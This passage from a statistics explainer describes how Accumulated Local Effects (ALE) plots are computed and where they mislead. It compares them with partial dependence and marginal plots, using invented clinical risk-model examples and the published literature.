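| Could it drop both kidney tests and retrain? | Refit importance for the group | 3.8 together | – |
| How much does the current model's accuracy depend on kidney function as a whole? | Grouped importance | 7.6 together | – |
| How strongly do the current model's predictions vary with one test, including its interactions? | Path-based ALE importance | 1 each | 0.25 |

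## How an ALE plot is computed

An ALE plot shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect, which importance scores do not show. Apley and Jingyu Zhu designed it to correct faults in two older curves, the partial dependence plot and the marginal plot. Both can misrepresent a feature's effect when features depend on one another.

### Partial dependence and marginal plots

Partial dependence plots include predictions for implausible combinations of features, such as a urea of 40 mmol/L with normal creatinine, and these can dominate the average. In an example by Apley and Zhu, 200 points lie along the diagonal $x_2 = x_1$ between 0 and 1, with random noise (standard deviation 0.05) added to both features. About 95% of the points with $x_1 = 0.3$ have an $x_2$ between 0.16 and 0.44. The partial dependence at 0.3 averages over all values of $x_2$ from 0 to 1, so roughly 70% of its predictions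 are for combinations that are rare in the data.

A marginal plot avoids these combinations by averaging predictions only over patients whose own value is close to $x$:

$$M_j(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x, X_{\setminus j}) \mid X_j = x\right]$$

where $f$ is the model and $X_{\setminus j}$ stands for all features except $j$. These patients are realistic, but those with high urea also tend to be older and to have higher creatinine, so the curve for urea includes the effects of age and creatinine. Statisticians know the same problem in regression as omitted-variable bias. Alibi's *Accumulated Local Effects*, part of the documentation of a Python library for explaining models, gives the example of a model that uses only a person's weight. Its marginal plot for height can still slope, because tall people tend to be heavier.

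The error can be large. If the prediction is $x_1 + x_2^2$ and the two features are nearly equal, as in the diagonal data, the marginal plot for $x_1$ is close to $x_1 + x_1^2$. This plot rises by 2 between 0 and 1, although $x_1$ itself contributes only 1.

### Averaging changes instead of predictions

An ALE plot also uses only patients with similar values of the feature, but it averages changes in their predictions instead of the predictions themselves. For a model with a smooth prediction function, Apley and Zhu define the curve as

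$$ALE_j(x) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(X_j, X_{\setminus j})}{\partial X_j}\ \middle|\ X_j = z\right] dz - c$$

The derivative is the local effect, the rate at which a patient's prediction changes as feature $j$ changes and the other features stay fixed. The expectation averages the local effects of patients whose value of feature $j$ is $z$. The integral accumulates these averages from the lowest value up to $x$, and the constant $c$ shifts the curve so that its mean over all patients is zero.

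LMU Munich's lecture slides *Accumulated Local Effect (ALE) plot* explain which problem each part of the formula corrects. Averaging over patients with similar values of the feature avoids the extrapolation in partial dependence plots. Using changes in the prediction removes the effects of other features, which distort marginal plots.

The second correction works because each patient serves as their own comparison. With the prediction $x_1 + x_2^2$, moving patient $i$ from $x_1 = a$ to $x_1 = b$ changes the prediction by

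$$(b + x_{i,2}^2) - (a + x_{i,2}^2) = b - a$$

The term for the second feature cancels, whatever that feature's value and however strongly the two features are correlated. Apley and Zhu compare this to paired differences in experiments. A trial that gives each patient both drugs in turn removes stable differences between patients in the same way.

Tree models need a more general definition of ALE because their predictions change in steps, so the derivative is zero between the steps and does not exist at them. Apley and Zhu divide the feature's range into intervals, take the difference in prediction between the edges of each interval, and define the curve as the limit as the intervals narrow.

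### The calculation

With real data, the analyst uses a fixed number of intervals, $K$:

1. Cut the feature's range at quantiles, so that each interval contains about the same number of patients. The lowest edge lies just below the smallest value and the highest edge at the largest.
2. For each patient, predict the risk with the feature set to the upper edge of that patient's own interval, then with it set to the lower edge, and subtract the second prediction from the first. Leave all other features unchanged.
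3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the mean of the resulting curve over all patients.

Steps 2 to 4 give the uncentred curve

$$\hat{g}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_{i,j} \in (z_{k-1},\, z_k]} \left[f(z_k, \mathbf{x}_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1}, \mathbf{x}_{i,\setminus j})\right]$$

where $z_0$ to $z_K$ are the edges, $n_k$ is the number of patients in interval $k$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. In step 5, all patients in an interval count with the curve's value at its upper edge.

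Six invented patients show how this works. Let $u$ be urea in mmol/L, let $A$ be 1 for a patient over 75 and 0 otherwise, and suppose the model predicts

$$\text{risk} = 0.05 + 0.01u + 0.01uA$$

Each extra unit of urea adds 1 percentage point of risk for younger patients and 2 for older ones. The edges of the urea intervals are 2, 6, 10 and 20.

| Urea | $A$ | Interval | Risk at lower edge | Risk at upper edge | Change |
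|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2–6 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0 | 2–6 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0 | 6–10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 6–10 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 14 | 1 | 10–20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1 | 10–20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The average changes in the three intervals are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.20. Adding them up in order gives a curve that starts at 0 at a urea of 2 and reaches 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30 at the ends of the intervals. Each interval has two patients, so the mean of the curve is (2 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.30) / 6 = 0.147. Subtracting this mean from every point gives the centred curve.

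| Urea | Accumulated change | Centred ALE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.147 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −0.107 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.047 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.153 | 0.35 |

The partial dependence curve rises by 0.015 per unit of urea throughout. The ALE curve rises by 0.010 per unit in the first interval, 0.015 in the second and 0.020 in the third, because the patients with higher urea are older.

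Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, show that partial dependence and ALE curves accumulate the same kind of difference and vary only in which patients they include. Partial dependence changes urea from 10 to 20 for all six patients. The predictions change by 0.10 for the three younger patients and 0.20 for the three older ones, an average of 0.15 over ten units. The partial dependence curve therefore relies on predictions for younger patients with a urea of 20, although the highest urea among them is 7. ALE uses only the two patients whose urea is in that interval.

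A marginal plot of the same model would be too steep. The average predicted risk for the patients in each interval is 0.17 at a urea of 8 and 0.35 at a urea of 15, a rise of 0.026 per unit. No individual patient's predicted risk rises by more than 0.020 per unit. The rest of the slope comes from comparing a group in which half the patients are over 75 with one in which all are.

### Intervals and categories

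Narrow intervals keep each patient close to their real value, since no patient moves further than the width of an interval. But they contain fewer patients, so their averages are less reliable. Chang and Chang tested this on 1,000 records with a known function that behaved erratically away from the data. The average error of the ALE curves fell from 80 with a single interval to 10 with five and 4.6 with ten, but was 5.0 with 40.

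The number of records per interval varies in practice. Apley and Zhu used 100 intervals for a dataset of about 17,000 records, or roughly 170 per interval. Alibi requires only four records per interval by default. It connects the values at the interval edges with straight lines and marks the feature's deciles on the horizontal axis, so that readers can see where the curve is based on few patients.

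In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) summarize the mathematical guarantee that the estimated curve converges to the model's exact ALE curve as the numbers of patients and intervals both increase, provided the number of patients grows fast enough relative to the number of intervals. They also note that researchers disagree about whether to use training or holdout patients. Apley and Zhu used training data.

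ALE compares neighbouring values of a feature, but categories such as hospital wards have no natural order. Apley and Zhu's software puts categories next to each other if their patients have similar values of the other features. Changing a patient's ward from intensive care to high-dependency, for example, usually creates a more plausible record than changing it to maternity. Alibi's developers advise against computing ALE for categorical features because they see no consistent definition for it and consider the results misleading.

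### Additive recovery

A model is additive if its prediction is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

For a model that sums one term $f_j$ per feature, the ALE curve of each feature equals that feature's term, apart from a vertical shift, no matter how strongly the features are correlated. Apley and Zhu call this property additive recovery. Moving feature $j$ from the lower to the upper edge of interval $k$ changes the prediction for every patient in the interval by $f_j(z_k) - f_j(z_{k-1})$, because the other terms stay the same and cancel. Adding these differences from the lowest edge, $z_0$, to $z_k$ gives $f_j(z_k) - f_j(z_0)$.

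Alibi illustrates this with the model $3x_1 + 2x_2^2$. The curve for $x_1$ is a straight line that crosses zero at about 0.45, the mean of $x_1$. At $x_1 = 0.7$, its height is 3 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.75. Each prediction of an additive model is the average prediction plus the heights of all the ALE curves at that patient's values.

Apley and Zhu point out in their slides, *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, that a feature's own term can be recovered as long as that feature takes part in no interaction, even if the model is not additive in the other features.

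Partial dependence plots have the same property, but marginal plots do not. The partial dependence and ALE plots of a strictly additive model therefore have the same shape at the interval edges. If their shapes differ there, the fitted model must contain interactions. Some may be real, as in the urea example, while others may exist only in regions without data, where a flexible model can behave as if two features interact when they do not.

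### Simulations with known effects

Apley and Zhu tested the methods on the diagonal data, where the true outcome was $x_1 + x_2^2$, so the correct curves are a straight line for the first feature and a parabola for the second. They first fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to 200 points without noise. The ALE curves were close to the correct ones, but the partial dependence curves were much less accurate, particularly at low values.

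The first few splits of the tree, shown in the slides, explain why. A point with $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.9$ has a true value of 1.01. No training point lies near it, and the splits place it in a group with an average of 1.62, because training points with such a high $x_2$ also have a high $x_1$. In the opposite corner, a point with $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.2$ has a true value of 0.94 but falls into a group with an average of 0.36. The full tree has finer splits but no data in these corners either. Partial dependence therefore comes out too high for low $x_1$, where it includes the first kind of error, and too low for low $x_2$, where it includes the second. The marginal plots of the two features were nearly the same, and each mixed the two effects.

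In the second simulation, Apley and Zhu added a little noise to the outcome and trained a neural network on each of 50 new datasets. All 50 pairs of ALE curves were close to the truth, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. The networks nevertheless explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, close to the maximum possible with that much noise. Good accuracy on new patients therefore does not show that a partial dependence plot is reliable, because those patients have the same correlations as the training patients.

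Newer simulations by Chang and Chang had more mixed results. They used six additive functions, so partial dependence and ALE had the same correct answer. The model was nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training records. With independent features, partial dependence was more accurate than ALE for all six functions, often by a wide margin. For $x_1 + x_2^2$ with a third, irrelevant feature, the average error was 0.031 for partial dependence and 0.109 for ALE.

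When features were correlated, ALE was more accurate for three of the six functions at the lower level of dependence and for four at the higher level. Even at the lower level, the first feature had a correlation of about 0.94 with each of the others. Correlation this strong should have favoured ALE, but ALE was not consistently more accurate.

The curves for the irrelevant feature suggest why. The partial dependence curves showed a clear upward or downward trend where none existed. The ALE curves were closer to zero on average but varied widely between datasets. Chang and Chang used 40 intervals for 300 records, so each interval held only seven or eight, and nearest-neighbour predictions change in jumps. ALE reduced the systematic error from extrapolation but added random error. For a small clinical dataset with weakly correlated features, a partial dependence plot may be the better choice.

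Chang and Chang also propose a variant of ALE that estimates each patient's slope from all the corners of a small cube around the patient's record, not just two points. It was more accurate than ordinary ALE in all 18 comparisons. However, the number of corners doubles with each added feature, so a model with 20 features would need about a million predictions per patient.

### Bike rentals

Apley and Zhu's real-data example is a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 11 features, including the hour, month, weather and temperature. It explained about 90% of the variance in cross-validation. Most of the ALE curves look as expected. For example, predicted rentals peak at about 8 a.m. and again between 5 and 6 p.m., and fall as the wind gets stronger.

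The ALE and partial dependence plots differ for the "feels-like" temperature, which is strongly correlated with the actual temperature. In the ALE plot, predicted rentals rise up to about 26°C and then fall, whereas in the partial dependence plot they keep rising even above 40°C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE plot because few people want to cycle in such heat.

This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the true curve. Both plots also describe the same network. Its predictions may really increase with the feels-like temperature when the other features have values that never occur in such heat, and the partial dependence plot includes those predictions. The ALE plot describes the network's behaviour near the recorded hours, which is usually what the reader wants to know.

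### Plots for two features

The single-feature curve is an average, so Apley and Zhu define a second-order ALE plot for the interaction between two features. The analyst divides both ranges into intervals, which produces a grid of cells, and computes a difference of differences for each patient in a cell:

$$\left[f(z_k, w_m) - f(z_{k-1}, w_m)\right] - \left[f(z_k, w_{m-1}) - f(z_{k-1}, w_{m-1})\right]$$

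Here $z$ and $w$ are the edges for the two features, and the patient's other features stay unchanged. In the urea model, raising urea from 10 to 20 adds 0.20 to an older patient's risk and 0.10 to a younger patient's, so the difference of differences is 0.10. It would be zero if the features did not interact.

The analyst then averages these values within each cell, accumulates the averages in both directions and subtracts the separate effect of each feature. The result, usually a coloured surface or a contour map, shows only the interaction, whereas a partial dependence plot for two features also includes their separate effects.

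This makes second-order plots easy to misread. In the bike data, the interaction between hour and weather ranges from about −50 to +60 rentals, because bad weather reduces rentals most at rush hour. Around midnight, the surface rises as the weather gets worse, which a reader could mistake for people renting more bicycles on stormy nights. After adding back the separate effects of hour and weather, Apley and Zhu found that worse weather lowered predicted rentals at every hour.

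Correlated features leave many cells empty. For instance, few or no patients may have a very high urea with a low creatinine. Apley and Zhu's software fills each empty cell with a weighted average from the nearest cells that contain data, and can mark these cells with black rectangles. Apley and Zhu prove that the value chosen for an empty cell outside the outer boundary of the data does not affect the surface inside that boundary.

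These plots can still omit interactions among three or more features. To check for them, Zhu and Apley suggest subtracting the average prediction, all the single-feature curves and all the two-feature surfaces from the predictions, then measuring how much of the variance remains. If almost none remains, higher-order interactions are negligible.

### Computing cost

An ALE curve for $n$ patients requires $2n$ predictions, one at each edge of every patient's interval, regardless of the number of intervals. A partial dependence curve with $K$ points requires $K \times n$ predictions because the feature is set to each of the $K$ values for every patient. For two features, ALE requires $4n$ predictions and partial dependence requires $K^2 \times n$.

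With 10,000 patients and $K = 100$, ALE requires 20,000 predictions for one feature, and partial dependence requires a million. For a pair of features, ALE requires 40,000 and partial dependence 100 million. Apley and Zhu drew each ALE plot of the bike data in less than a second on a laptop. A partial dependence plot with $K = 100$ took about five seconds for one feature and eight minutes for two.

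Saving a few seconds hardly matters for a single curve from a typical clinical dataset, and the analyst can shorten the calculation by using fewer points. The speed advantage is more useful when the model is slow, or when the analyst wants to examine many pairs of features or repeat the analysis on hundreds of resampled datasets.

### Reading the vertical axis

Zero on the vertical axis of a centred ALE plot means the feature's average effect, not a risk of zero. Some analysts add the model's average prediction to the whole curve, which makes the scale look like that of a partial dependence plot. In the urea example, the average prediction for the six patients is 0.223, and the shifted curve runs from 0.077 at a urea of 2 to 0.377 at a urea of 20.

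According to Alibi, an ALE value compares the effect of a feature at a given point with the feature's average effect. When features are correlated, these heights do not show how far the predicted risks of patients with those urea values are from the average. The patient with a urea of 20 has a predicted risk of 0.45, which is 0.227 above the average, but the ALE value is only 0.153. Accelerated Data Science's *Accumulated Local Effects*, the manual page of another software library, is therefore incorrect for correlated features when it describes an ALE value of $b$ as a prediction $b$ above the average.

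The slope is easier to interpret. The curve rises by 0.20 between 10 and 20, so raising urea from 10 to 20 for patients in that interval increases the model's predicted risk by an average of 20 percentage points. Apley and Zhu warn against extending this reading across the whole range. Each part of the curve describes only the patients found there, so the total rise may not apply to any one patient. The urea curve rises by 0.30 between 2 and 20, but the same change would add 0.18 to a younger patient's predicted risk and 0.36 to an older patient's.

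An ALE plot's vertical scale depends on which model output the analyst gives to the software. Zhu and Apley allow either the predicted probability or the log-odds. On the probability scale, a rise of 0.05 is an increase of 5 percentage points in predicted risk. On the log-odds scale, a rise of 0.7 multiplies the predicted odds by $e^{0.7}$, or about 2.

A model's ALE curves can have different shapes in log-odds and in probability. A logistic regression without interactions is additive in the log-odds, and ALE recovers the terms of an additive model, so each curve is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. The probabilities are not additive, so their curves bend. *Accumulated Local Effects for classifying flowers*, from Seldon, the company that develops Alibi, shows this for a logistic regression that identifies three species of iris. For one species, the curve for petal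 width slopes downward in log-odds but is almost flat in probability.

In a clinical risk model for a rare outcome, a feature that matters mostly among low-risk patients will have an ALE curve that is steep in log-odds but nearly flat in probability. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a risk of 0.1% to only 0.27%, but raises a risk of 30% to 54%. The probability scale suits decisions that depend on absolute risk, such as operating when the risk exceeds 10%. The log-odds scale makes it easier to compare the curve with published odds ratios, but it can fail for random forests, which may predict a risk of exactly 0 or 1, for which the log-odds are infinite.

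## Where ALE plots mislead

An ALE plot averages over the patients found near each value of a feature, so the shape of the curve depends on those patients as well as on the model. In the urea example, every patient's predicted risk follows a straight line, but the ALE curve bends upwards because the patients with higher urea are older and have steeper lines. The slope of the curve at any urea value is

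$$0.01 + 0.01 \times (\text{share of patients over 75 at that value})$$

The bend therefore does not show that the model responds more strongly to urea at high levels. At a hospital where the older patients had the lowest urea, the same model's curve would start steep and then flatten.

### Interaction combined with correlation

The bend requires both an interaction between the features, so that patients with the same urea can have different slopes, and dependence between them, so that the mix of patients changes with urea.

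Apley and Zhu work out the case of a model that multiplies two features, $f = x_1x_2$, where both are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Raising $x_1$ by one unit changes a patient's prediction by $x_2$. Patients with $x_1 = z$ have an average $x_2$ of $\rho z$, so that is the average slope at $z$. Accumulating these slopes gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho x^2$, and centring the curve gives

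$$ALE_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(x^2 - 1) \qquad\text{while}\qquad PD_1(x) = 0$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the ALE curve is at −0.45 when $x_1$ is average and at 1.35 when $x_1$ is two standard deviations above or below average. A reader could take this U shape to mean that the feature is dangerous when too low or too high. With a correlation of −0.9, the same model produces an upside-down U. But each patient's own curve is a straight line that rises if $x_2$ is positive and falls if it is negative.

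A logistic regression without interaction terms can show the same effect if the analyst plots probabilities. When risks are low, the predicted probability is roughly a product of one factor per feature, so the features interact on that scale. Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a coefficient of 0.5 per standard deviation. For a single patient, the curve for the first feature is 2.7 times as steep at two standard deviations above the average as at the average. The ALE curve steepens about sixfold over the same range, because patients with a high value of the first feature tend to have a high value of the second.

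### The dispute over the bend

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, examines a linear model with an interaction:

$$y = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$$

The first feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The partial dependence curve for $x_2$ is the line $210 + 0.5x_2$, whatever the correlation between the features. The ALE curve is $2.3x_2 - 0.018x_2^2$ plus a constant when the correlation is −0.9, and $-1.3x_2 + 0.018x_2^2$ plus a constant when it is 0.9. The table gives the slopes.

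| Correlation | ALE slope at $x_2 = 40$ | ALE slope at 50 | ALE slope at 60 | Partial dependence slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

If the correlation is negative, a reader would conclude that the effect of $x_2$ levels off. If it is positive, the reader would conclude that the effect accelerates, although the model is the same. If the analyst fits the regression without the interaction term, both kinds of plot show a straight line with a slope of 0.5.

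Grömping argues that single-feature plots must give sensible results even when features interact, because analysts usually start with them. Molnar and colleagues suggest ALE for dependent features but warn that its curves can be unintuitive for simple linear models with interactions.

Apley and Zhu had already considered this objection for the product example. They acknowledge that if a model multiplies a term for one feature by a term for the remaining features, the partial dependence curve has the shape of the feature's own term even when the features are correlated. The ALE curve is guaranteed to have that shape only if the features are independent.

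They doubt, however, that this property is desirable when features are dependent. When $\rho$ is large and positive, raising $x_1$ increases the prediction for most patients with an above-average $x_1$ and lowers it for most of the others. The U shape shows this pattern, which is missing from the flat partial dependence line. They call the debate "largely academic", because nobody should rely on single-feature curves alone when interactions are strong. With either method, plotting both features together reveals the interaction.

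This answer only helps readers who see the second plot. A reader cannot tell from a single ALE curve whether a bend comes from the model's response to the feature or from a change in the mix of patients. Drawing separate curves for groups of patients can show which. Grömping proposes a stratified partial dependence plot, with one curve for each range of the second feature. For the urea model, the curves would be straight lines with slopes of 0.02 for patients above 75 and 0.01 for those below, and separate ALE curves for the two age groups would have the same slopes.

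### Reading the curve for one patient

An ALE curve misleads readers who take it as a forecast of what would happen if one patient's value moved across the whole range while everything else stayed fixed. With interactions, the curve may not even match the change in that patient's predicted risk. Apley and Zhu point out that the forecast is wrong even for a model without interactions, where the curve matches the change in the prediction exactly. For example, moving urea from 2 to 40 mmol/L with creatinine held at a normal level creates a combination that hardly any patient has. The model still produces a prediction there, but the data contain almost no outcomes to support it.

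An ALE plot is correctly read as a series of local comparisons. Apley and Zhu illustrate this with a feature whose effect is $x^2$ between 0 and 1, divided into ten equal intervals. The average prediction rises by 0.01 across the first interval, 0.03 across the second and 0.19 across the last. Joining the ten pieces into one curve makes the overall shape easier to see, but the curve applies only to combinations of values that occur in the data. Even a local comparison describes the model's predictions and does not show what would happen if treatment changed the feature in a patient.

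### Opposite effects that cancel out

An ALE curve can be flat for a feature that changes every patient's prediction. In the simulation by Molnar and colleagues that produced a nearly flat partial dependence curve, the outcome was

$$y = 3x_1 - 6x_2 + 12x_2\,\mathbb{1}(x_3 \ge 0) + \varepsilon$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}(x_3 \ge 0)$ is 1 when $x_3$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. All three features were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome falls by 6 per unit of $x_2$ in one half of the cases and rises by 6 in the other half. Because the features are independent, averaging local changes cancels the two effects just as averaging predictions does.

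Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,000 observations and drew individual conditional expectation curves, each of which shows how the prediction for one case changes as a single feature varies. The curves for $x_1$ all rose similarly, while some curves for $x_2$ rose and others fell. The slopes of the $x_2$ curves differed most when $x_2$ was close to zero. These plots show that $x_2$ interacts with another feature, but they don't identify that feature. A two-feature plot of $x_2$ and $x_3$ showed that the interaction was with $x_3$.

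Individual curves have the same weakness as partial dependence, which is their average. They follow each patient across the feature's whole range, including implausible combinations of feature values. In *RHALE*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) simulated two nearly identical features and a prediction that rose, then fell, then stayed at zero as their sum increased. Near the data, all cases with the same value of the first feature responded in the same way, but the individual curves showed several different shapes.

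RHALE, short for robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE, instead measures how much the local effects differ among cases with similar values of the feature. At the value $z$, the spread is the standard deviation

$$\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} - \mu(z)\right)^2\ \middle|\ X_j = z\right]}$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average local effect at $z$, which is the slope of the ALE curve. The spread is zero if the feature has no interactions. The method draws the accumulated spread as a band around the curve, and shows the distribution of the local effects in each interval below it. For a feature with slopes of −5 and 5 in two equal groups, the curve is flat, but the lower plot has two clusters, at −5 and 5.

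A feature's effect can vary widely in size but almost always have the same direction. In a neural network that Gkolemis and colleagues trained to predict Californian house values, the effects of latitude and income varied considerably between areas, but higher latitude lowered the prediction and higher income raised it in almost all of them.

A narrow spread of slopes can also mislead. In the urea example, the slopes in the middle interval are 0.01 and 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The spread is zero in the other two intervals because all patients in each belong to the same age group. The band therefore misses much of the interaction that bends the curve. In the product example, the interaction bends the curve more as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, but the spread, $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, falls from 1 to 0.44.

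Gkolemis and colleagues also misinterpret one of their own examples. Their outcome includes the term $10x_2\,\mathbb{1}(x_3 > 0)$, but they take the flat curve and zero spread for $x_3$ as confirmation that it is unrelated to the outcome. When $x_3$ crosses zero, the outcome jumps by $10x_2$, a value between −10 and 10. The method misses this jump because it uses derivatives, which are zero on both sides. Differences across an interval that contains zero would have a standard deviation of about 5.8, revealing the jump. An analyst can calculate the spread of such differences for any model, including a random forest.

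The standard deviation shows how much patients differ but not in what way. The distributions show more, but only within each interval, so a reader can't tell whether the patients with steep slopes at low feature values resemble those with steep slopes at high values. Regional methods address this by splitting the data into groups with similar effects and drawing a separate curve for each group. Heiß and colleagues name two such methods, REPID and GADGET. In Molnar and colleagues' simulation, a split at $x_3 = 0$ would give one falling line and one rising line.

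### The number and width of intervals

An estimated ALE curve also depends on how the analyst divides the feature's range into intervals. According to Fritz, in *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, centring largely removes the influence of the starting value, but not that of the intervals. The curve is a straight line within each interval, so an interval from 10 to 20 hides any threshold at 15.

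Wide intervals also bring back extrapolation, because ALE moves each patient's value to both edges of the interval while holding the other features fixed. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022), in *DALE*, tested this with a function that behaves wildly away from the data. They divided the squared error of the estimated curve by the variance of the true one, so a flat line would score 1. The error was 22 with two intervals, 0.78 with five and 0.34 with 20.

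Differential accumulated local effects (DALE), an alternative to ALE, calculates the model's slope at each patient's real values, averages the slopes within an interval and multiplies the average by the interval's width. It doesn't alter any patient's values, and its error stayed at or below 0.1 for small numbers of intervals. With 50 intervals, both ALE and DALE gave inaccurate, jagged curves because each interval held too few records. DALE needs a model with usable derivatives, such as a neural network, so it does not work for random forests or boosted trees. RHALE builds on DALE and has the same restriction.

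Narrow intervals contain fewer patients, which matters most for models whose predictions jump, such as trees. Heiß and colleagues show that the sampling variance of the ALE curve depends on the variance of the changes in patients' predictions across each interval, divided by the number of patients in it. In a smooth model these changes shrink with the interval, but a step in a tree keeps its height however narrow the interval around it is, so doubling the number of intervals roughly doubles the step's contribution to the variance.

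RHALE chooses the intervals automatically. In a wide interval, a slope that changes with the feature looks like disagreement between patients, which inflates the measured spread. RHALE searches for cut-points that minimize the total measured variance, weighted slightly toward wide intervals, and requires a minimum number of records in each interval, typically a twentieth of the data. The resulting intervals are narrow where the slope changes quickly and wide where it is constant. Gkolemis and colleagues tested RHALE on a function made of five straight segments, two of them very short. With 500 records, it was more accurate than any fixed number of equal intervals.

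### Sparse extremes

Very high and very low laboratory values are often the most important clinically, and few patients have them. Suppose an analyst divides 1,000 patients into 20 groups of 50 by urea, and the highest group runs from 25 to 60 mmol/L. The software predicts the risk of all 50 patients at both 25 and 60. For a patient with a urea of 26 and moderately raised creatinine, it therefore predicts the risk at a urea of 60 with the same creatinine, a combination that may not exist. The ALE curve is also straight from 25 to 60, however the model's predictions vary in between. If only one patient has a urea of 60 and that value is a typing error, the last point of the curve describes a level that nobody had.

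RHALE's usual minimum number of patients per interval has a similar effect, since the 1% of patients with the highest potassium can never have their own interval. Heiß and colleagues left out the first and last of 100 points when they compared curves, to avoid problems at the boundaries, but in a clinical plot those points may interest a doctor most.

Equal-width intervals keep patients closer to their real values but can leave some intervals nearly empty. Because the curve is a running total, an error in one interval affects every later point, and centring then spreads the error to earlier points too. In a hypothetical kidney ward with 1,000 patients, only four have a creatinine between 200 and 400 µmol/L. Three have changes in predicted risk of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 across that interval. The fourth has an unusual combination of other features and a change of 0.30, which doubles the interval's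 average from 0.06 to 0.12.

| Creatinine interval | Patients | Average change without the unusual value | Average change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–200 | 600 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 200–400 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 400–800 | 396 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The next table gives the centred curves. In the first, the middle interval has an average change of 0.06.

| Creatinine | Centred ALE without the unusual value | Centred ALE with it | Shift |
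|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.084 | −0.108 | −0.024 |
| 200 | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.024 |
| 400 | 0.016 | 0.052 | +0.036 |
| 800 | 0.066 | 0.102 | +0.036 |

These four patients, one in a thousand, shift the whole curve. The slopes in the two well-filled intervals are still correct, but any comparison between low and high creatinine is wrong by 0.06. The number of patients on each side of the four patients' interval determines how this error splits into −0.024 and +0.036. If the four were in the highest interval instead, more than 99% of the error would fall on the last point and the rest of the curve would hardly move.

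Marking individual patients' values along the axis of a single-feature ALE plot would show where a long straight segment is based on a few scattered values. Apley and Zhu consider these marks unnecessary because intervals cut at quantiles all hold the same number of patients, but equal counts do not show how far apart those patients' values are.

### Heaped and discrete values

Quantiles can produce unequal groups when many patients share the same value. Nurses, for example, often record respiratory rate as one of a few common numbers. If 40% of patients have a recorded rate of 18, about four of ten quantile cut-points will fall on 18, and the software must merge them. This leaves fewer intervals than the analyst asked for, and one holds many more patients than the others. For discrete features, Apley and Zhu mention placing the edges at the values that occur in the data.

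Equal-width intervals can fall between recorded values and contain no patients. The software cannot calculate an average change for an empty interval, so it has to fill in a value. Heiß and colleagues identify such intervals as a source of bias in ALE estimates.

In a test of DALE on the bicycle rental data, Gkolemis and colleagues found that the relative error of ordinary ALE for the hour of the day grew from 0.04 with 100 intervals to 0.83 with 15, while DALE's grew only from 0.007 to 0.09. They attribute the difference to unrealistic records. However, they measured error against a curve with 200 intervals, and the hour takes only 24 values, so at least 176 of those intervals were empty. Many interval edges also fell at fractional hours, which were absent from the network's training data. The result is therefore weak evidence about features with many distinct values, such as creatinine.

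### Unordered categories

The order in which the software places categories such as wards can change the differences between them on an ALE plot, but only if the categorical feature interacts with other features in the model.

Suppose a hospital has three wards of equal size. All medical patients are over 75, all surgical patients are younger, and intensive care has equal numbers of both age groups. Compared with the medical ward, the model adds 0.02 to the predicted risk of any patient on the surgical ward. For intensive care, it adds 0.05 for younger patients and 0.15 for older ones. The software averages each change between neighbouring wards over the patients in both.

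If the wards are ordered medical, surgical, intensive care, the step from medical to surgical adds 0.02 to the predicted risk. The step from surgical to intensive care adds an average of 0.055, which is 0.03 for the three quarters of patients in that comparison who are 75 or younger and 0.13 for the quarter who are over 75. Intensive care then appears to be 0.075 riskier than the medical ward. If the order instead places medical and intensive care next to each other, three quarters of the patients in the comparison are over 75, and the difference is 0.125.

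Apley and Zhu's software measures how much patients differ between each pair of categories. For each of the other features, it computes the distance between the two categories' distributions, such as the largest gap between their cumulative curves, and then adds up these distances. Multidimensional scaling then places the categories on a line so that similar ones are close together. In the example, the distance in age is 1 between the medical and surgical wards and 0.5 between intensive care and either of them, so intensive care goes in the middle. This order avoids a direct comparison between the medical and surgical wards, whose patients differ most.

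This ordering of the wards reduces extrapolation, but it comes from the data and not from any property of the wards. A hospital with a different mix of patients could get a different order, and its plot would then not be directly comparable. The direction of a line drawn across the categories also has no meaning, so separate bars are a safer way to display the values.

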